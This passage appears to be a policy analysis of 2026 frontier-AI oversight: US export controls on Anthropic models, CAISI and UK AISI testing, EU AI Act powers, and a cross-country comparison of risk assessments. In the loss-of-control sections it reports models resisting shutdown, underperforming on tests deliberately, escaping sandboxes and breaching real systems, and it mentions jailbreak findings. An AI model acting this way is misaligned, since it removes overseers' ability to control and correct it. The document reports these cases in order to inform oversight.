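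This is hard to reconcile with the centre's website, which shows that it did not stop publishing altogether. NIST has since posted assessments of three Chinese models: GLM-5.2, which came out a week after the reported order; Kimi K3, in July; and GLM-5.3, in September. It also published advice on AI incidents in October and draft guidance on uplift studies in November.

None of the assessments posted since June is of an American model. Most likely, the pause applied only to American models, or officials soon lifted it for Chinese ones. The pause may also have changed less than it seemed to, because the centre's list of posts shows no report devoted solely to an American model since its joint tests with Britain in late 2024, although its comparisons with Chinese models include American scores.

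The published assessments may also have become narrower. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, complained in August that the latest ones reportedly left out propaganda and censorship. In its own AI Action Plan, the administration had told the centre to study how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". An American company can still learn from its government how well a Chinese model writes code, but it may not be able to find out how the model answers questions about Taiwan. The government provides even less information about the weaknesses of American models.

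### The case for and against closeness to the White House

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials might soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

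The events of 2026 give both sides some support. Before the White House made this request, the centre's findings seem to have had little effect on the largest decisions about frontier models. A direct line to the White House could fix that. But the White House removed Burns within days under the old arrangement, so the centre's formal distance had not made it very independent.

Publication would be a better protection than distance. If the centre publishes its methods and most of its results, outsiders can notice when a conclusion does not follow from the data. They would not have this check if the centre reported privately to the White House and published nothing about American models, so the two changes together are more worrying than either one alone. There are good reasons to keep some results secret, such as a working method for attacking a power station, but they do not apply to an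 overall score or a description of how the testers obtained it.

### June 2026 as a test

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they and the government select together. This part of the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

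The order does not name CAISI and gives NIST's director only a consulting role. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was unusually dangerous in biology but ordinary at hacking would not qualify. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, notes that major developers might also decline to take part, or that the review might be too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money and leaves it unclear who should do some of the technical work.

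Ten days after the signing, the government used a much stronger tool.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on voluntary early access |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | The department lets selected partners use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | The department lifts its controls on both Anthropic models |
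| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has approved a broad release of GPT-5.6 |
| 31 July | Date on the finished voluntary framework |

The department used its power over exports and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's analysis. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off worldwide. The government showed it could act within hours, but only with a measure that also cut off American hospitals, banks and security teams that used the models.

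### What officials knew

Five Democratic U.S. senators (2026) wrote in August that the department had cited an undisclosed security concern, "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the finding apparently came from Amazon and that the decision did not follow formal testing or agreed thresholds. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But Transformer says the outcome depended mostly on a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

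A jailbreak alone would be weak grounds for singling out one company. In 2025, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for each system it tested, though some took far more work than others. To justify the ban, officials would need to know what the jailbreak allowed an attacker to do, how much effort it took, and whether the attacker could get similar help from a rival model. They may have had classified answers. The senators asked the administration how it would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a fixable weakness or an unacceptable ability, which suggests that Congress had not seen those answers.

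The public knows even less about the evidence on GPT-5.6. OpenAI said it had shown the government the model's capabilities and limited the release at the government's request. The reported approval came 12 days later, and nobody has published a test result that explains the delay or the approval.

The legal basis was also uncertain. American export rules treat some releases of technology to a foreigner inside the country as exports, but according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, they fit chatbot access poorly. The government could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule containing the category that would have covered model weights.

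### Whether this is licensing

In *The Many Open Questions*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He makes the argument at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He argues that no single step created a licence requirement, but that after the government had punished one company, the others could not safely refuse its requests. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 only two weeks after the action against Anthropic, then waited for permission to release it widely. *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the June measures in the same way.

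A compulsory permit system would need authority from Congress. The order invokes none, so the courts would quickly block such a system, according to a commentary in Just Security. Informal pressure under a "voluntary" system may be harder to contest, because a company that gives in to a request has no binding order to challenge.

There is a reasonable case against the term. A true licensing system makes it illegal to release a model without permission, and nobody has shown that frontier models in general face such a rule. The export controls lasted 18 days. OpenAI may have cooperated for its own reasons, such as wanting government customers or fearing an attack that used its model. Conner also accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

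Later records show that the government stayed involved. After the non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents, officials found 30 records and withheld them all, according to *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a summary of the government's letter by the small news site Bot Mutiny. One record is the seven-page framework, and another 28 are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials were therefore clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework, and were still doing so in mid-September.

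These messages are good evidence that the government helps decide who gets a model first, but they do not show that it can veto a release. "Licensing" fairly describes what happened to the two companies in June, when one had just lost access to its own products. Whether the term fits later releases depends on a document that the administration refused to disclose, despite an agreement it had made in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

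The government says disclosure could gravely damage national security. This is plausible for the benchmark, since published test questions would soon end up in training data. It is less convincing for procedural matters, such as how long a review lasts and how a company can appeal. The senators also warned that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models, which American officials cannot switch off.

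### Britain's larger institute

UK AISI also depends on companies' consent, because it can't compel a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a weakness. In *Governance of artificial intelligence* (May 2024), the House of Commons science committee was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not given the institute access to models before release. The institute has since tested many unreleased models, so access has improved, but a company could still withdraw it.

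The institute has two other advantages over its American counterpart, CAISI. It regularly publishes results on named American models, and in August 2026 it published an account of its own testing incident. It also seems to have more influence over developers and the rest of government. Transformer notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is imperfect evidence of better testing, because CAISI may have reported its findings privately. Within government, the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

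If the institute found an unacceptable danger, it would have to persuade the developer or ministers to act. Persuasion has worked for individual flaws, which companies usually want to fix, but it might fail if the remedy were to postpone a product worth billions of pounds.

British access also depends on the American government. All the leading closed models that the institute tests come from American companies, and a ban on foreign nationals like June's, read literally, would cover British testers. Conner lists as an open question whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, Britain could lose early access even if the companies were willing to provide it, and the institute's bigger budget would be of little help.

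### The European Union's legal powers

The European Commission, through its AI Office, is the sole enforcer of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains. Its enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026, and it does not need a developer's consent to use them.

Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If these don't show whether the developer complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself, with access through an interface or to the source code. It may appoint outside experts to do this, which partly makes up for any shortage of experts on its staff. It can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million,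 whichever is higher.

It is unclear whether the Commission has used any of these powers. It can request information without announcing it, so a lack of public cases would not prove that the AI Office had done nothing. Developers of models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so there are fewer older models to investigate.

Some of the detailed guidance that companies follow is not binding. The Commission's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as incidents that developers must report, but they only give the Commission's interpretation of the law, and a court could disagree. Developers can also choose whether to sign the accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI has signed.

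The European system has much of what the American senators asked for, including published rules, defined powers and a court that can review fines. But it is slower, because officials must first request documents and then justify an evaluation, so they will not take a model offline in 90 minutes. The Act also applies mainly to models sold in Europe. A developer could avoid it for a time by launching elsewhere, and Europeans would still be exposed to attacks by people who used the model abroad.

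### Audits of the state's own expertise

Public auditors have mostly examined how governments use AI, not how they supervise its developers. Their findings are still relevant because governments need to recruit specialists for both. Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), and 70% described skills as a barrier to adopting AI. A year later, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that about half of the digital and data roles the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. UK AISI's staffing is thus an exception within the British state, and the regulators who would have to act on its findings may have a much greater shortage of experts. The science committee had called the government's £10 million for preparing those regulators clearly insufficient.

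In December 2023, the US Government Accountability Office checked whether federal agencies knew which AI systems they had. Of the 20 agencies that reported any, 15 had incomplete or inaccurate inventories. Agencies may have improved since then, but one without an accurate list could not quickly find out which of its services would fail if a model went offline, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did in June.

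None of these audits tested whether a government had an emergency plan for a dangerous model. The best evidence on this comes from June, when the United States had no dedicated procedure and turned to export law. The senators asked what standards would govern emergency action and how a company could present technical evidence or appeal. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Such a law could also require officials to obtain the testing centre's assessment before they act, or within a few days afterwards if there is no time.

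## Where official assessments agree and where they differ

A government that cannot test frontier models has to rely on other bodies' conclusions, which sometimes seem to contradict each other. A fair comparison of these conclusions has to include China, whose companies make the strongest open-weight models, and countries such as India and Singapore. It also has to separate real disagreements from cases where two bodies answered different questions.

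### China's safety framework

China's most comprehensive official account of AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which has had a new version every September since 2024. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), TC260, which sets many of China's technical standards for AI, issued version 2.0 with the national computer emergency response centre. Both work under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator. Experts from universities, laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed.

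The framework's contributors used expert judgement to list nearly thirty risks and pair them with technical countermeasures. According to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), version 1.0 covered risks inherent in the technology and in its use, and version 2.0 added wider effects on society, such as those on employment. Version 2.0 also introduced grading based on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely. The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn it into binding standards much faster than the United States would.

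Version 2.0 warns that terrorists might learn about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons from models that retrieve information while answering. One proposed remedy is to keep such material out of the training data, but that would not stop a model from finding it through a search. On loss of control, the first version already raised the possibility that AI might one day copy itself and seek power. Version 2.0 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Its remedies include circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations.

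TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* replaced version 2.0 in September 2026 and covers agents and robots much more extensively. It describes models that refused to shut down, deliberately did worse in tests, or escaped isolation and broke into real systems. TC260 attributes these cases to "industry reports" without naming the models, so readers cannot check them.

Chinese officials also acknowledge gaps in their own testing. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that China still lacked regular professional tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. According to the legal scholar Zhang Linghan in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Chinese rules do not require developers to regularly attack their own frontier models to find weaknesses, and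 rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

### Tests by the Shanghai AI Laboratory

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes Shanghai AI Laboratory as state-backed. The laboratory tests models, and its director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs TC260's group on AI safety, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #26*. The laboratory is therefore close to the people who write China's standards, but its results are not government findings.

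Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between agents. The researchers considered where people would use a model, who might cause harm and which abilities would make the harm possible. They then used two thresholds, a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk, to place each model in a green, yellow or red zone.

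The 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that no model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion. For biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, updated five of the seven areas in February, leaving out biology and chemistry as well as collusion. Their main cyber test, PACEbench, has 32 environments:

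| Type of target | Number | Share of total score | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine with a known flaw | 17 | 20% | 0.59 |
| Several machines, usually including some safe ones | 7 | 30% | 0.37 |
| A chain of machines that the agent must enter in order | 5 | 30% | 0.13 |
| A machine behind a current web firewall | 3 | 20% | 0.33 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first overall, with 0.335 out of 1, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.280. The best Chinese model, Qwen3-max, scored 0.190. No agent completed the hardest chain, which involved three flaws across two connected networks.

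Liu and colleagues write that no model got past a firewall, but they give three models a firewall score of 0.33, which would be one success in three. They may have given partial credit. Several models score 0.05 on the seven mixed networks, but if each network counted only as solved or unsolved, the lowest score above zero would be 0.14. Without the disputed points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would drop to about 0.27 and GPT-5.2 to about 0.21, but the order of the ten models would not change.

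The February tests also covered behaviour. When researchers made 1–5% of a model's training data misleading, the model became dishonest on unrelated subjects. Safety reminders protected agents only superficially against bad behaviour they had picked up from their own memory and tools.

### India and Singapore

India's IT ministry published its *India AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025. The guidelines find no need for a separate AI law yet, and propose a national database of incidents and a risk framework based on evidence of harm in India. They do not measure what models can do. At the release of the second International AI Safety Report, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw called the world's risk management frameworks "still immature". He tied safety in India to inclusion and institutional readiness, which the British and American testing institutes do not measure.

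Singapore's closest equivalent to a risk assessment is an expert document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which expresses more alarm than most official texts. It states that evaluations no longer rule out a high risk of biological weapons misuse, and that a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years. It also describes a broad expectation that cyber abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview will spread and cause disruption within months. The abilities did spread, with GLM-5.3 coming close to them that autumn, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks by September.

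### Five questions compared

Official bodies have published much more of their own test data on cyberattacks than on any of the other four questions.

| Question | Assessor | Conclusion | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | UK AISI | Two models solved a range with strong security controls every time | Dec 2026 | Own tests |
| | US testing centre | GLM-5.3 is the most cyber-capable open-weight model | Sept 2026 | Own tests |
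| | China: Liu and colleagues | No model completed the hardest attack chain | Feb 2026 | Own tests |
| | UN panel | Models find flaws in widely used operating systems | July 2026 | Research review |
| | International AI Safety Report | AI helps find flaws, but nobody has reported a fully automated real attack | Feb 2026 | Research review |
| Biological misuse | UK AISI | AI helps novices write feasible laboratory instructions | 2025 | Randomised trial |
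| | US testing centre | GLM-5.2 answers sensitive questions more often than American models | 2026 | Own tests |
| | China: Shanghai AI Lab | Most models may have passed the warning line | July 2025 | Own tests |
| | UN panel | AI lowers the expertise needed, but the size of the danger is unknown | July 2026 | Research review |
| | International AI Safety Report | Models have relevant knowledge, but their practical effect is uncertain | Feb 2026 | Research review |
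| Loss of control | UK AISI | Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | Aug 2026 | Test incident |
| | US testing centre | Not assessed | – | – |
| | China: TC260 | Some models have resisted shutdown and hidden their abilities | Sept 2026 | Industry reports |
| | UN panel | All three conditions for it were present in one breach | Sept 2026 | Incident review |
| | International AI Safety Report | Early signs of the abilities, but not enough to cause it | Feb 2026 | Research review |
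| Jobs | UK government | No clear answer to many policy questions | Jan 2026 | Research review |
| | US testing centre | Not assessed | – | – |
| | China: TC260 | Demand for traditional labour falls significantly | Sept 2025 | Expert judgement |
| | UN panel | No clear conclusion | July 2026 | Research review |
| | International AI Safety Report | No overall effect in two countries, but fewer jobs for some young workers | Feb 2026 | Research review |
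| Adequacy of governance | House of Commons science committee | Money to prepare regulators is clearly insufficient | May 2024 | Parliamentary inquiry |
| | US Government Accountability Office | 15 of 20 agencies had faulty lists of their AI systems | Dec 2023 | Audit |
| | China: official quoted by CNR | Regular tests of safeguards are still missing | Sept 2026 | Official's statement |
| | UN panel | Over 40 types of instrument, whose effects governments rarely measure | July 2026 | Research review |
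| | International AI Safety Report | No single safeguard is reliable, and most risk management is voluntary | Feb 2026 | Research review |

### Why the conclusions differ

When an official body doesn't mention a risk, the usual reason is that the risk falls outside its mandate. The American centre studies security threats, not employment, so its silence on jobs doesn't mean it thinks they are safe. It gives advice on agents that exceed their limits but doesn't estimate how likely people are to lose control of AI. TC260, by contrast, is preparing for future standards, so it has good reason to list any risk that a standard might address.

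The bodies also count different things as harm. Sheehan and Singer write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main purpose of China's binding AI rules. American testers have instructions to look for Communist Party talking points, so the same answer repeating the official line on Taiwan could improve a model's result in a Chinese assessment and worsen it in an American one. Western governments also classify risks differently from one another. Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) contrasts the EU's AI Act, which sorts risks by severity, with NIST's framework, which sorts them by whether they affect people, organisations or ecosystems.

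Access to models matters most when assessing dangerous abilities. UK AISI can have developers' filters switched off, but the Shanghai researchers chose from models already available, so filters may have lowered the scores of some American models.

The standard of proof varies even more. UK AISI's trial on laboratory instructions estimated an effect with a margin of error. The Shanghai researchers and the Singapore Consensus instead report that a risk cannot be ruled out. That phrase applies whether a test leaves a 1% or a 50% chance of danger. Such a finding may be enough to justify precautions, but two bodies that report it may still disagree about how large the risk is.

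### The attack that no model could finish

The clearest apparent contradiction concerns long cyberattacks. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues concluded that AI could not yet do the planning needed to get through a complex network. In April, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

The two institutions' findings differ mainly because Liu and colleagues stopped adding models on 31 January, more than two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. No earlier model had finished the British range either, so the institutions agree about the models that existed in January.

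Their methods also differ in ways that partly offset each other. The Shanghai researchers stopped an agent after 150 steps on the longer tasks, which may have ended some promising attempts. Older models still failed the British range, which allowed much longer attempts, so the step limit is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The Chinese scoring is more generous because a model gets full credit if it succeeds at least once in five attempts. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would have about a 67% chance of full credit (1 − 0.8⁵), while UK AISI would report its success rate as about 20%.

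Later Chinese evidence also suggests rising risk. In August, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the organisation's own risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. The February conclusion describes the models of 2025, so it may no longer hold in December.

### Real disagreements

China's TC260 and the UN panel seem to disagree about jobs. Version 2.0 of TC260's framework describes "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor", while the panel thinks current research allows no clear conclusion. The panel's position is better supported, because employment studies have found mixed results and TC260 gives no figures for its statement. TC260 may have meant to describe a future risk. If so, its wording is too strong, but the two bodies agree.

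The disagreement over export controls is about values, and no test could resolve it. TC260 lists other countries' export controls among the safety risks of AI, because they can cut off the supply of chips, software and services. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls as a safety measure when it restricted two Anthropic models. Governments that depend on foreign chips will probably keep judging export controls differently from governments that control the supply.

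Each government also worries about the other country's models. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reported. The Republican chairs of two House committees worry about American companies' dependence on Chinese open-weight models. These concerns are compatible, and TC260 itself criticises both closed models, whose safeguards outsiders can hardly audit, and open models, whose safeguards users can remove.

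Governments disagree more openly about who should act on the findings. The UN panel and China both favour international cooperation on AI, though China also promotes its own organisation for it. *AI Safety in China #23* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally.

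### Separate evidence and repeated evidence

Agreement is most convincing on cyberattacks, because British, American and Chinese testers used largely different tasks. The Shanghai results also support the American finding that Chinese models trail, and a state-backed Chinese laboratory has no obvious reason to favour Anthropic or OpenAI. But the Shanghai test doesn't measure how many months Chinese models trail by, and Google's Gemini-3-Pro and xAI's Grok-4 both scored below the Chinese model Qwen3-max. The results are therefore evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI led in cyber at the start of 2026, but not that American models in general did.

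Some of the other agreement comes from shared sources. The *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus both use the example of a largely automated cyberattack in 2025 that Anthropic reported was carried out with its own model. Liu and colleagues justify their update with METR's finding that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. Bengio and colleagues also rely on METR's work, as does UK AISI, so a mistake in it could affect Chinese, British and international conclusions at once.

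To assess biological misuse, UK AISI ran a trial measuring what people could do, while the Shanghai laboratory tested models' knowledge and their ability to find faults in experiments. The results are separate evidence, but neither measures the chance of an attack. Statements that high risk is "no longer ruled out" seem to rest largely on evaluations by the few companies that build the models, so repeating them adds little evidence.

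The sources on loss of control probably describe three separate incidents. Agents carried out attacks in UK AISI's tests, and OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. The Straits Times reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 also got past a UK AISI testing sandbox in August. TC260's example of a model that broke into real systems to improve its test score closely resembles the Hugging Face breach and is probably the same event. These incidents show that agents from several companies can exceed their limits, but not that people were unable to stop them.

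The bodies agree most widely that governance lags behind. The most systematic evidence comes from the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation with close ties to the CAC, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge helped lead the project. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* scored 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August. Most countries had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

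The conference's finding matches the UN panel's finding that governments seldom measure whether their rules work. But the two are not fully independent, because Zeng Yi, one of the leaders of the conference's project, also led an index of AI governance that the UN panel cites. The conference's assessment also relies on published arrangements, so it could credit a country with a reporting rule that nobody follows. The assessment warns against reading its results as a ranking.

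Published comparisons of official assessments focus on institutions and contain little on whether assessors reach the same conclusions. Carnegie Endowment (2024) compared the British-led scientific report with the process the UN was planning, and criticised the report for its narrow scope, limited set of participants and short mandate. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* compares the agencies that would take part in talks between the United States and China. It finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions, and that China has a similar problem.

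To compare results directly, institutes would need to run the same tasks on the same models with the same limits. The international testing network has done this, but without China. At the first meeting of TC260's AI safety group in March 2026, Zhou Bowen called for countries to explore recognising each other's evaluation results, which is a possible way forward.
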